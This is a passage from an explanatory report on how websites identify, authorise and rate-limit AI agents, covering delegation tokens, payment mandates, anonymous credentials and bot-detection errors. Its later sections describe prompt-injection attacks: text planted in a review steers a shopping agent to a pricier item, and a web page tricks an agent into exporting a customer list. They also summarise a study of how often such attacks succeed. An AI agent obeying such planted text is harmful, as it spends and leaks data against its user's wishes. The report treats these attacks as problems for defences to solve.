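Becker also sets out a scale with four levels of user identity. Some kind of scale makes sense, because sites need different amounts of information about their visitors. A shop doesn't need to know anything about someone reading a product review, but it may need to recognise a returning customer, and a wine merchant has to know that the buyer is an adult.

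Becker announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo points out that Cloudflare has not named the members. The membership matters because only the operators know which user is behind each request, so the scheme can't be widely used without companies like Meta and OpenAI.

In the meantime, Cloudflare offers its customers Hashed User IDs, which seem to need no help from operators. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes them as codes that Cloudflare generates on its own servers as traffic passes through to a site. The site can use a code to trace an account's activity over time and block that account without affecting other people who use the same agent.

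Unlike the pseudonym that the reCAPTCHA team wanted, the Hashed User ID identifies an account at the site. It presumably can't distinguish between users who haven't logged in, so it would help a bank far more than a shop that lets guests pay by card. The 20 thieves in the earlier example could all have paid as guests.

### Permission that a site can check

Even a user with a perfect record may not have asked for the order an agent is placing. To check, the site needs evidence of delegation, meaning that the user gave the agent limited authority. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating part of a task also transfers authority and responsibility, and that someone has to be accountable for the result.

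Many agents act as their users, without any delegation. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an employee whose agent uses the employee's access to the company's customer database. A web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at two in the morning. The logs show an ordinary export by a legitimate employee, with no sign that software did it while nobody was watching.

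The usual way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password is OAuth, in which the program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. An extension published in January 2020 allows a token to name both the person and the program. The contents of such a token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-7f3a",
  "act": { "sub": "agent.example" },
  "aud": "shop.example",
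  "scope": "place-order",
  "exp": 1796515200
}
```

The first line identifies the user and the second identifies the agent acting for that user. The remaining lines limit the token to placing orders at one shop until the end of 5 December 2026 UTC. The service that issues the token signs it, so the agent can't change the limits. If something goes wrong, the shop can find both the agent and the user in its log. Darinor writes that most agent software still doesn't use the extension.

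South, Marro and colleagues (2025) similarly proposed building on OAuth in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. One token would identify the user, another would describe the agent, and a third would record what the user has allowed the agent to do. They also proposed translating permissions that users write in ordinary language into precise rules a computer can enforce. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that society needs shared systems outside the agents, including ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, report incidents and reverse harmful actions. Unlike a permission alone, their proposal covers what happens after a bad purchase.

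Delegation gets more complicated when an agent passes part of its job to another agent. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Alan Karp argues that sites should not refuse a permission just because one agent passed it to another (Karp, 2026). A practical reason to accept such permissions is that an agent that can't pass on a limited permission may pass on its whole token instead, and the site will then be unable to tell the two agents apart.

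The safer course is to let agents pass on permissions but never enlarge them. Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, applies this rule to a permission's scope, spending limit and duration, among other things. If the user's grant is number 1 and the first agent's grant to a second agent is number 2, the main conditions are:

scope 2 ⊆ scope 1

spending limit 2 ≤ spending limit 1

expiry 2 ≤ expiry 1

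The symbol ⊆ means that the first grant allows everything the second allows. A site starts with the user's signature, then checks that the agent named in each grant signed the next one and that no grant allows more than the one before it.

Checking each chain separately can miss overspending. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $40, and the agent gives two helpers a limit of $40 each. Neither helper's limit is above the user's, so two different shops could each accept a $40 order, and the user would pay $80. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total across shops, most obviously the company that handles the payments. *PACT* (2026), another proposal submitted to the IETF, limits how often an agent can use some permissions, which also requires someone to keep count.

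All of these are proposals by individuals or small groups. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the drafts by Pidlisnyi and others have no official standing.

### Payment schemes and a standard for businesses

Payment companies have a strong reason to settle the question, because they handle disputes over who authorised what. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised.

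When Google launched the protocol, it offered two ways to buy something. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop confirms its contents and price, and the user signs a mandate for exactly that basket. For a later purchase, such as concert tickets that go on sale at night, the user signs a mandate in advance with conditions like the type of goods and the highest price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

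Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an agent that Visa has approved sends a shop the same kind of signed requests as Web Bot Auth uses. The agent indicates whether it has come to browse or to pay, and can pass on details that help the shop recognise an existing customer. The signature is good evidence that Visa has accepted the agent, but Google's mandates give better evidence of what the user wanted, so a shop might reasonably want both.

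The designers of Google's AP2 protocol argue on its website that the industry needs a single open standard. Otherwise, a user's agent might work with only some shops, small shops would struggle to pay for several integrations, and nobody could collect the same warning signs of fraud from all agent payments. A single standard looks unlikely for now, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will. In September 2026, Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, said the question of who is behind an agent's purchase, and how anyone could confirm it, was still unresolved. His World Economic Forum article, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), calls for human authorisation and spending limits that others can verify cryptographically.

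Another group has begun work on a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses in general. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as its developers. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes an immediate problem for them. Agents get stuck at checks that a visitor is human, even on the sites of partners such as Walmart, because the defences can't recognise agents the company wants to let in.

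The members include an agent operator (Meta), a retailer (Walmart) and a payment processor (Stripe), so the group could test a standard on real orders fairly soon. Amazon is not on the list and, according to ClawBeat, deliberately blocks Muse. A standard can help shops recognise the agents they want, but shops can still refuse agents. In late November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were also working together on protocols for agents.

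### One teapot, from instruction to order

A purchase under signed delegation could combine these ideas. For example, the woman who wants a teapot for her brother might tell her agent at noon to find a blue one for no more than $40.

1. The agent turns her instruction into a permission and shows it on her phone. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it.
2. The agent compares several shops, chooses a teapot that costs $34 with delivery, and passes the payment to a second agent that specialises in checkouts. It signs a narrower permission for that agent.
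3. The checkout agent sends the shop a signed order with both permissions attached.
4. The shop checks the signatures, compares the order with both permissions, and makes sure that neither has expired or been cancelled.
5. It applies its own rules and accepts the order, then sends the woman a receipt.

| | Her permission | The checkout agent's permission | The order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | One blue teapot | One particular blue teapot | That teapot |
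| Shop | Any | shop.example | shop.example |
| Highest price | $40 | $34 | $34 |
| Delivery | Her brother's address | Her brother's address | Her brother's address |
| Time limit | Midnight | 12:30 | Placed at 12:20 |

If the checkout agent tried to pay $38, the shop would refuse the order. The woman had allowed that much, but the first agent had not.

The last two steps follow *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses. *Know Your Agent* recommends that a service check who sent the agent and what that person allowed, then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. The shop might accept an order for a teapot immediately but ask the woman to confirm one for 30 gift cards. The receipt lets her see what the agent did in her name and challenge it. The shop's limits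 also cover agents that work in a customer's own browser and carry no permission.

A signed permission would also help protect the shop from a customer who falsely tells the bank that the agent acted without approval. Srivastava and Paul expected this to be the easiest fraud.

The card thief from the earlier example could produce an equally complete set of permissions. He would open an account with the same operator, approve the purchase on his own phone and supply the stolen card number. Every signature would be valid, because the thief did authorise the purchase. To stop him, someone has to confirm that the phone's key belongs to the card's owner. The bank that issued the card is best placed to do that, which is a good reason to involve the payment networks. An operator that signs on its users' behalf offers weaker evidence, because the shop has only the operator's word that the user agreed.

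### When the agent misreads its user or a page redirects it

A mandate records what the user approved, but the agent may buy the wrong thing. If the woman's agent picks a blue teapot from a doll's house set, the order still meets every condition in the table. She could have written "holds at least a litre", but few people can predict every mistake an agent might make.

Deliberate interference is worse. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can plant text on a web page that an agent reads and mistakes for instructions. The attacker might use a hidden sentence in a review to tell shopping agents that only the $39.99 gift edition is safe to use. The agent then buys that edition, and the price is within the limit. The shop itself may have planted the sentence, in which case the company checking the mandate is also cheating the user.

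In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks on web agents succeed with different combinations of language models and harnesses, the software that shows a model web pages and carries out its decisions. The attacks were harmful requests from the user, instructions planted on a page, and deceptive page designs. The researchers paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task, and counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could complete the harmless version. Otherwise, an attack might have failed only because the agent couldn't use the page, for example because it couldn't find the "Pay" button.

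Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time against the open-source harnesses and less often against commercial agents, which still had meaningful weaknesses. The 32.55% is an average over all three kinds of attack, including those in which the user had bad intentions, so the success rate of planted text alone may differ. Wu and colleagues used only attack methods that at least two earlier studies had shown to work, and a determined attacker might find better ones. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent with a valid permission is still doing what its user wanted.

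Some agents also behaved unsafely when the page contained no attack. The model and the harness both strongly affected the results, so a signature that identifies only the operator leaves out much of what determines how easily an agent is misled. Two changes to the harness helped against attacks from web pages. One filtered what the model could read on a page, and the other tied each plan to the user's original goal.

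Proposals for delegation mostly do not address this problem. *AIP* (2026), a draft that traces an agent's authority back to a named person, explicitly excludes preventing prompt injection from its scope. It does let someone revoke a hijacked agent's credentials immediately, but this shortens the attack only if someone notices it.

Permissions are more useful for limiting the damage. A hijacked agent that holds the woman's card number could spend up to her credit limit, while one that holds only the teapot permission could waste at most $40. The delivery address matters as much as the price, because if the permission doesn't specify it, planted text could have the teapot sent to a stranger and still pass every check. But an agent with narrow permissions has to come back and ask whenever the best choice falls slightly outside them.

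The woman would catch the doll's teapot and the stranger's address if she had to approve the final basket and looked carefully. But people who have to approve everything tend to stop reading, and an agent that needs approval can't buy tickets while its user sleeps. Tomašev and colleagues suggest stricter limits on actions that can't be undone. By that reasoning, the agent could buy a returnable teapot without approval but would need it for a non-refundable flight.

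Mistakes can also spread when agents delegate to one another. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule, without checking whether it makes sense. If the first agent misunderstands "teapot", the checkout agent will buy the wrong one with a valid permission. The researchers want agents to stop and ask when a request is allowed but ambiguous.

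### What a stable pseudonym reveals

If a shop can use pseudonyms to recognise a returning thief, it can also use them to recognise every other returning visitor. *Explaining unlinkability* (Rijo, 2026) defines unlinkability as an observer's inability to tell whether two pieces of information, such as two logins or two purchases, relate to the same person. A stable pseudonym deliberately removes that protection, because the shop has to link a visitor's visits to build a record of their reputation.

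The loss of privacy is greatest if an operator uses the same pseudonym everywhere. A pharmacy, a newspaper and a job site could then combine their records and find that the person who bought a pregnancy test also read about employment law and applied for a new job. If one of them knew the person's name, the other two could learn it.

An operator can prevent this by giving each user a different pseudonym at each site. It could calculate them as:

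pseudonym = H(secret key, user, site)

H is a hash function, as in the signatures described earlier. The shop gets the same pseudonym each time the woman's agent visits, the pharmacy gets a different one, and neither can connect the two without the operator's secret key. *PACT* proposes pseudonyms of this kind for agents. Sites can't link her visits by comparing these pseudonyms, but they can still link them if she gives both sites the same email address.

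Using a separate pseudonym at each site also prevents a person's reputation from following them. A thief caught at one shop arrives at the next with a new code and no history. Only the operator can connect the two codes, so the feedback channel and the operator's honesty matter more. The operator also holds a record of every site its users' agents visit, which would be valuable to advertisers, investigators and anyone who broke into its systems.

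Within a single site, a pseudonym still links all of a user's visits. If the woman's agent looks at baby clothes for six months and then places an order, the order links her name and address to everything the agent looked at before. Someone who browses in person can reduce such tracking by deleting cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise a browser. An agent's user can't delete a pseudonym that the operator attaches to every request. The operator could replace it every month, but each change would also erase the records of honest users and thieves alike.

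Cloudflare has warned about sites tying access to stable identifiers, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of the company's April article. Its own Hashed User ID is a milder case, since a site already recognises the accounts that people log in to. Requiring a pseudonym for every page would be a bigger change. If the Intermediation Principle preserves a shop's right to ban a customer who sends an agent, it should also preserve the customer's ability to read a page without being recognised. Sites could ask for a pseudonym only at login and checkout, where linking visits prevents the most harm. For agents that are only reading, they could use rate limits or anonymous tokens, which vouch for a visitor without linking the visits.

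## Anonymous tokens that vouch for a visitor's conduct

A pseudonym lets a shop hold a visitor responsible for past conduct, but only by linking the visits. Anonymous tokens aim to get the same result without linking them. Cloudflare describes the difficulty as a trilemma, in which an access control system can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

The web is decentralised and anonymous by default. Anyone can visit with any software, and a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Accounts make visitors accountable, because a ban follows the account, but they also reveal who is visiting. Keeping visitors both anonymous and accountable probably requires someone to set and enforce rules, which would make the system less decentralised. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that achieves both for the same party. The closest example it can find is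 the system of certificates that prove a website's identity, in which issuers have to follow common rules.

The trilemma is an observation about existing systems, and nobody has proved it. Cloudflare's examples are loose, since it counts "Log in with" buttons as decentralised although many of them lead to a few large companies. Cloudflare also ends the same article by calling for all three properties together, in a web that is private, open and accountable.

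The reasoning behind the trilemma supports it better than the examples do. A ban works only if the banned visitor can't easily start again. When visitors are anonymous, someone has to make starting again hard by rationing something they need, and whoever does the rationing becomes a gatekeeper. The trilemma therefore holds unless many independent parties can share the rationing.

### How Privacy Pass works

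Most of the current proposals build on Privacy Pass. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates it to 2018, when its purpose was to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's addresses, from endless Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. It has four roles:

- The client is the browser or agent that holds tokens and spends them.
- The attester checks something about the client, such as whether it solved a CAPTCHA or belongs to a paying customer.
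- The issuer signs tokens for clients that a trusted attester has approved.
- The site decides which issuers to trust and what a token entitles its holder to do.

For AI agents, Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) assigns the attester's role to the operator. The operator has users log in and lets each one collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour. If a shop requires a token for every request, no user can send it more than 100 requests an hour, even though the shop can't tell which user sent which request. An operator that lets its users collect too many tokens risks losing the issuer's trust.

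The scheme works only if nobody except the issuer can make a token and nobody, including the issuer, can tell who received it. A signer normally sees what it signs, but blind signatures meet both conditions by letting the issuer sign a token without seeing it.

### A blind signature in small numbers

Suppose an issuer publishes the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Everyone divides each result by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The two exponents undo each other, so cubing a number and then raising the result to the seventh power gives back the original number.

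1. The client chooses the message 5 and a secret factor, 2. It cubes the factor to get 8 and multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7. It sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power. The answer is 823,543, which leaves 28, and the issuer returns that number.
3. The client divides 28 by its secret factor and gets 14, the signature on its message.
4. The client shows a site both numbers, 5 and 14. The site cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

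The factor disappears because the issuer's exponent acts on it as well as on the message:

(5 × 2³)⁷ = 5⁷ × 2²¹ = 5⁷ × 2 (mod 33)

Dividing by 2 leaves 5⁷, which is exactly what the issuer would have produced if it had signed the 5 openly.

The issuer never saw the 5 and can't work it out from the 7, because a client with the message 13 and the factor 4 would also have sent 7. When a shop receives the numbers 5 and 14, the issuer can confirm that it signed the message but can't tell for whom.

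Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the secret exponent, so real issuers commonly use a 617-digit modulus. In real systems, the message is a random 32-byte string, and the site stores each one so that it can refuse a copy. These systems also hash the message before signing. Without that step, a forger could choose 14, cube it modulo 33 to get 5, and present 14 as the signature on 5.

### What single-use tokens can't do

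Clients redeem billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day across Cloudflare's network, mainly for relay services that hide users' IP addresses. Apple and Google's Chrome also use the protocol in such services. Mozilla attributes the services' success partly to the small number of companies involved, which agreed beforehand on who would issue and accept tokens. Three limits matter more on the open web.

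Each token can be used for one request. With blind RSA, the method in the example, issuing 1,000 tokens takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic before the client opens a page. The client can't reduce this traffic by showing the same token to two shops, because they could compare records and link the visits.

Nobody can withdraw a token after the issuer has signed it. If a thief collects 100 tokens and the shop recognises an attack at the second request, the other 98 remain valid. The issuer can't cancel them because it doesn't know which ones they are.

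Privacy Pass also has no channel for sites to report on an issuer's quality, such as when a shop notices a lot of abuse from visitors with one issuer's tokens. New issuers therefore struggle to earn a reputation, and sites have good reason to stay with familiar ones.

### A balance that falls with bad conduct

Two newer designs deal with the first two limits. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace a stack of tokens with one credential, which the client can present up to a fixed number of times at each site able to check it. The client can make several requests at once, and the sites can't link the presentations to one another. But an ARC credential can't be revoked, so a thief can still use up the whole allowance.

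In Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), each credential stores a balance that the site can change but can't read. It also contains a nullifier, a random number that the client reveals when it spends the credential. The site checks that the nullifier is new, and the client proves that its balance is above zero. The site then deducts a charge and issues a replacement credential, called a refund, with the remaining credits and a fresh nullifier that the site can't see.

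For example, a shop might start every visitor with 10 credits, charge one for each page and charge four for a declined card. A card thief's agent would get this far:

| Request | Balance before | Charge | What the shop returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a teapot's page | 10 | 1 | The page and a credential worth 9 |
| Tries a stolen card, which the bank declines | 9 | 4 | A credential worth 5 |
| Tries a second card, also declined | 5 | 4 | A credential worth 1 |
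| Tries a third card, also declined | 1 | None | No credential |

After the third declined card, the thief has spent the old credential and has nothing to replace it. The shop has enforced the same three-card limit that it could with a pseudonym, but without keeping a record of the visitor. A customer who mistypes her card number once loses four credits and carries on shopping.

The proof about the balance is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that a balance of 9 is above zero, the agent can prove that the 8 credits left after spending one can be written in binary (1000) within a fixed number of digits, which is impossible for a negative number. The digits stay hidden, so the shop learns only that the agent has at least one credit.

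An agent can use an ACT credential for only one request at a time, because it needs the refund before it can send the next. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists this as an advantage because it stops a thief from copying one credential to a hundred machines. The limit also slows an honest agent that wants to open twenty product pages at once.

Cloudflare suggests combining the designs. An agent would use an ARC credential once at each site and receive an ACT credential whose balance depends on its conduct there. An agent that ignored one site's robots.txt would lose access to that site but not to others.

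The company also measured what the methods cost. Multiplied out to 1,000 requests, including issuing the tokens or credentials, its figures give these approximate totals:

| Method | Server time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA, single-use | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| VOPRF, a faster single-use method | 0.16 seconds | 0.16 MB |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 0.29 MB |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2.0 MB |

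ARC and ACT take much less work to issue than 1,000 separate tokens but more work to check, and checking happens at every request. Cloudflare accepts that they are appealing more for what they allow than for their efficiency.

Both also currently require the site that checks a credential to hold the issuer's secret key, as VOPRF tokens do. A credential from Cloudflare therefore works only at sites behind Cloudflare, which is far from decentralised. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

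### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. (It is unrelated to the delegation draft of the same name.) The project aims to spread the job of vouching for visitors among many organisations. Mozilla argues that if a site knows each visitor is subject to a limit, it doesn't need to know who they are or even what software they run. The limit has to depend on something an attacker can't easily get many of, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing.

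PACT calls an organisation that vouches for people an Anchor, and one that sets the limits a Moderator. If the woman who wants a teapot subscribes to a newspaper, her first visit to a shop might work like this:

1. While she reads the news, the newspaper acts as an Anchor and gives her browser an endorsement, a single-use token.
2. When she reaches the shop, her browser proves to the shop's Moderator that it has an endorsement from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts. It doesn't reveal which one.
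3. The Moderator records the endorsement as spent and issues a credential with a starting balance.
4. The browser presents the credential as she shops, and the Moderator raises or lowers the balance according to her conduct.

The shop can be its own Moderator or use a company that serves many sites. If it shares a Moderator, a visitor's conduct at one site affects her access to all of them, for better or worse. Through PACT, the shop learns only whether she has a credential in good standing, not her name, newspaper, balance or earlier visits.

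Hiding the Anchor matters because anyone who saw a list of the organisations that vouch for a person would learn a lot about them. Even one endorsement from a clinic or a trade union would be revealing, and the full list might be unique to that person.

An agent can carry its user's credentials, so that the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, write that a site can't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent is presenting it. The balance then depends on the visitor's conduct, whether or not the visitor is automated. No proposal goes much further toward judging agents by conduct. Alternatively, an operator can act as the Anchor for its own agents, and Moderators can put such Anchors in a separate group. A site with reasons to treat agents differently would prefer this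 arrangement.

Mozilla explains the tokens in terms of limits, which fits the design better than the claim in Cloudflare's announcement that they prove "a human is in the loop". A newspaper subscription shows that somebody paid for a newspaper, but the subscriber can give the credential to a script.

PACT is still only a design. Its developers met at Cloudflare's London office in early May 2026 to settle open questions, according to an invitation from Schlesinger (2026) of Google. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (2026) reported in June that the partners had given no date for deployment. In July, Schlesinger, Jackson of Mozilla and Meunier of Cloudflare submitted drafts to the IETF under the name MoLE. The drafts have the same roles as PACT but never mention it. The IETF has opened a mailing list for the work, a much smaller step than forming a working group.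 In *MoLE Protocols*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) offer two ways to handle endorsements and three ways to handle credentials, including ACT, and say that none is final.

### Problems PACT has yet to solve

Hiding the Anchor protects visitors but prevents Moderators from matching a visitor's starting balance to the strength of the Anchor. If a Moderator gave a bank's customers more credits than users of a free email service, the starting balance would reveal which Anchor had vouched for them. Mozilla accepts that everyone has to start at the level suitable for the weakest Anchor, so a Moderator that adds a free email service to its list also has to lower the starting balance for the bank's customers. This gives Moderators a reason to accept only a few strong Anchors, which would recreate the gatekeepers that PACT was supposed to avoid.

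The Moderator also can't see which Anchor vouches for the most abusers. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which several servers would add up to reveal only the total for each Anchor. This would fill the third gap in Privacy Pass, the lack of feedback on an issuer's quality. But the feedback section of the July draft from Schlesinger and colleagues contains only a "TODO".

Abusers can collect endorsements, too. According to the draft, someone who can make X requests before losing a credential and holds E endorsements can make X × E requests in total. A thief can therefore get around a limit on declined cards by collecting endorsements, just as by collecting pseudonyms. *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts a trade in farmed tokens and argues that the obvious remedy, tying tokens to approved hardware, would bring back the system that PACT's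 designers reject. One of the candidate protocols makes endorsements expire after a set period, so farmers couldn't stockpile them. They could still run thousands of accounts, and whether that is profitable will depend on how carefully Anchors check their users.

Even with good cryptography, these tokens don't guarantee anonymity. Two visits from the same home IP address are easy to link. Timing is another clue, because a browser that has to fetch a new credential responds more slowly than one that already has it. A dishonest Moderator could also identify a visitor by giving them 137 credits and everyone else a different number, then demanding presentations until the credits run out and counting them. Schlesinger and colleagues want browsers to limit how many presentations they make in one place, which would make the count useless.

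Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) discusses the longer-term threat from quantum computers. An eavesdropper could record exchanges today and analyse them once a capable machine exists, so the MoLE drafts set a goal of privacy that would survive such analysis. They don't yet set the same goal for protection against forgery, because a future machine can't forge a token in the past. The blind signature above already meets the privacy goal, because every possible message fits the number the issuer saw and no amount of computing power can pick out the right one. Newer credentials will need other methods, and Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) warns that quantum-safe algorithms are often too resource-intensive to serve as direct replacements.

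### How far PACT escapes the trilemma

If PACT works as intended, it will have all three properties to some degree. Many Anchors could do the rationing, nobody could link a visitor's credentials, and misconduct would have consequences.

This accountability is limited, though. Rescorla and Barnes state that their scheme for anonymous agents, which uses Privacy Pass and ARC, can't support lists of banned senders or audits of a bot's behaviour. A credit balance improves on that by letting a site cut off a visitor without knowing who it is, but the site has to decide while it is handling the request. If a cardholder disputes a payment three weeks later, the credential behind the order has already been replaced, and the shop can't find its successor. The shop can still block the card number and delivery address from the order, but it would have nothing to block for a scraper that never bought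 anything.

Decentralisation is just as partial. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that a larger Moderator has an advantage, because it learns more about visitors' behaviour and its bans can take effect at more sites. A small shop may therefore do better with the largest Moderator available, even if it is free to run its own.

The trilemma therefore remains as a trade-off. A design can have some of each property, but a site that wants to ban a particular person or investigate a past incident has to accept less anonymity for its visitors.

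### Trusting the device instead

Device attestation is the main alternative to these tokens. A phone or laptop contains hardware that only its maker controls, and this hardware can sign a statement about the device and the software running on it. The method is attractive in practice because genuine phones are expensive to buy by the thousand, the check takes no effort from the user, and it needs no network of newspapers and banks to vouch for people.

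Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal applied the idea to the whole web. It would have told sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla objects that users would have lost control twice, first to the company that decided which devices to approve, and then to sites that decided which software to admit. If sites had adopted lists of approved browsers, a new browser could hardly have found any users. Google gave up the plan in 2023. Minutes from a W3C (2023) meeting in September of that year record the end of work on it for the web, along with the principle that nobody should ship features requiring specific browsers. (The W3C sets standards for web pages and browsers.)

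Apple's Private Access Tokens have been in use since 2022 and are less intrusive. An Apple device receives a limited batch of Privacy Pass tokens, which sites can't link to one another. Mozilla credits Apple for the tokens' privacy and for showing that rate limits are useful to sites, but objects that the tokens still depend on hardware the owner doesn't control. The design also relies on the attester and the issuer not sharing what they know, which is reasonable to assume of two chosen companies but not of an open system that anyone can join.

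Attestation is also weak evidence of good conduct, because a card thief with a genuine iPhone would pass the check. Like requiring a phone number or a subscription, it makes posing as a thousand different visitors expensive, but it doesn't show what any one visitor intends.

### When a proof becomes a demand

Cloudflare itself warns that if anonymous credentials can prove any property of a visitor, sites could start to require that proof. A token might now show that someone solved a CAPTCHA, but a site could later insist on one that only recent phones can obtain, or on proof of an Apple or Google account. Those demands would exclude people with older phones and people who avoid both companies. Privacy makes such demands easier to impose, because users have less reason to object when a site learns nothing else about them.

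In the July drafts, Schlesinger and colleagues include a protocol called Longfellow that lets a visitor prove possession of an existing digital credential, such as a mobile identity document, without revealing its contents. They present it as a convenience, since issuers of those documents wouldn't have to adopt new cryptography. But a site could use the same method to admit only people with a government's digital ID.

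Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access by blocking shared IP addresses and requiring accounts, and that without anonymous proofs they will tell visitors to change browser, link an account or switch off their VPN. When a site requests a proof, users can see what it is asking for and their browser can refuse on their behalf, whereas fingerprinting usually happens without their knowledge. This is a good reason to prefer proofs to fingerprinting, but a weaker reason to expect proofs to replace it, because a site can easily ask for a token and fingerprint the visitor as well.

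Cloudflare also proposes judging any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device and browser, run any operating system and reach the web. It writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

Web Environment Integrity would have failed this test. PACT could pass it, since a home-made browser can store endorsements as well as Chrome can. Under the MoLE drafts, browsers would randomly ignore some requests for optional credentials, so that sites have to keep working for visitors who have none. But the protocol doesn't prevent a site from accepting only two Anchors, and Cloudflare doesn't say who would apply the test or enforce it.

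Mozilla wants sites to fall back on CAPTCHAs or new accounts for people for whom no Anchor will vouch, so that these people are no worse off than now. But Mozilla also says that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans, so abusers would use this fallback too. A site could prevent this by refusing everyone without an endorsement, but that would also exclude a person with a home-made browser and no subscriptions.

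## Legitimate users blocked by mistake

Suppose a site receives a million sessions in a month, and 1% of them are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, so the site blocks 9,500 abusive sessions and 9,900 legitimate ones. Even with a detector this accurate, more than half of the blocks are mistakes, because legitimate sessions outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1.

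The same detector gives very different results at sites with a different base rate, meaning the share of sessions that are abusive:

| Base rate of abuse | Abusive sessions blocked | Legitimate sessions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

A legitimate visitor has the same 1% chance of being blocked at all three sites, and the detector's seller could truthfully advertise the same accuracy to each. But nearly every block at the first site stops an abuser, while ten out of eleven blocks at the third stop someone who meant no harm.

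Catching more abuse would hardly improve the results in the middle row. A detector that caught every abusive session would block 500 more of them, but it would still block 9,900 legitimate sessions. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare 8,910 of those legitimate sessions and make nine in ten blocks correct. No setting removes both kinds of error, so a site can only choose where to put the cutoff. Willison (2024), in *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, quotes the writer Molly White's warning that any limit on bots will let some of them in and keep some people out.

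### Who runs into the blocks

The 1% is an average, and some users are wrongly blocked more often than others. Suppose 5% of the legitimate sessions come from people using VPNs, and the detector flags 15% of those. VPN users then account for 7,425 of the 9,900 mistakes, while everyone else has about a 1 in 380 chance of being wrongly blocked in each session. The detector also blocks the same people repeatedly, because it reacts to traits that stay the same between visits.

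Mozilla says that people who browse in a private window, use a VPN or turn up their browser's defences against fingerprinting run into registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs. This happens because stronger privacy protection makes them harder for a site to tell apart from bots. Mozilla gives no figures for how often it happens. Searles and colleagues, whose CAPTCHA study appears below, could cite only anecdotal evidence that Tor users get more and harder puzzles.

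Some sites unintentionally block VPN users by limiting the number of requests from each address. Staff behind a company proxy have the same problem. If 40 employees open a page after an email from their manager, and the page takes 30 requests to load, the server receives 1,200 requests from one address. If those requests arrive within ten seconds, they exceed even the limit of 100 requests per second that Cloudflare gave as an example for shared addresses.

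The best recent measurement of blocking, *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026), used automated browsers instead of people. The researchers visited the front pages of 10,000 popular websites between 27 February and 2 March 2026. They opened each page in Chromium and Firefox, using both a normal window and "headless" mode, which shows nothing on a screen. All visits came from a data centre in Nuremberg, and the researchers did nothing to hide the automation. They counted a visit as blocked if the server answered with an error code that commonly signals refusal.

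Headless Chromium was blocked by 15.2% of the sites, and the other three browsers by about 7% each, although all four had harmlessly loaded one page and left. Much of the difference came from the word "HeadlessChrome" in Chromium's headers. When the researchers removed that word and revisited the sites that had blocked only headless Chromium, 590 of the 784 that responded let it in.

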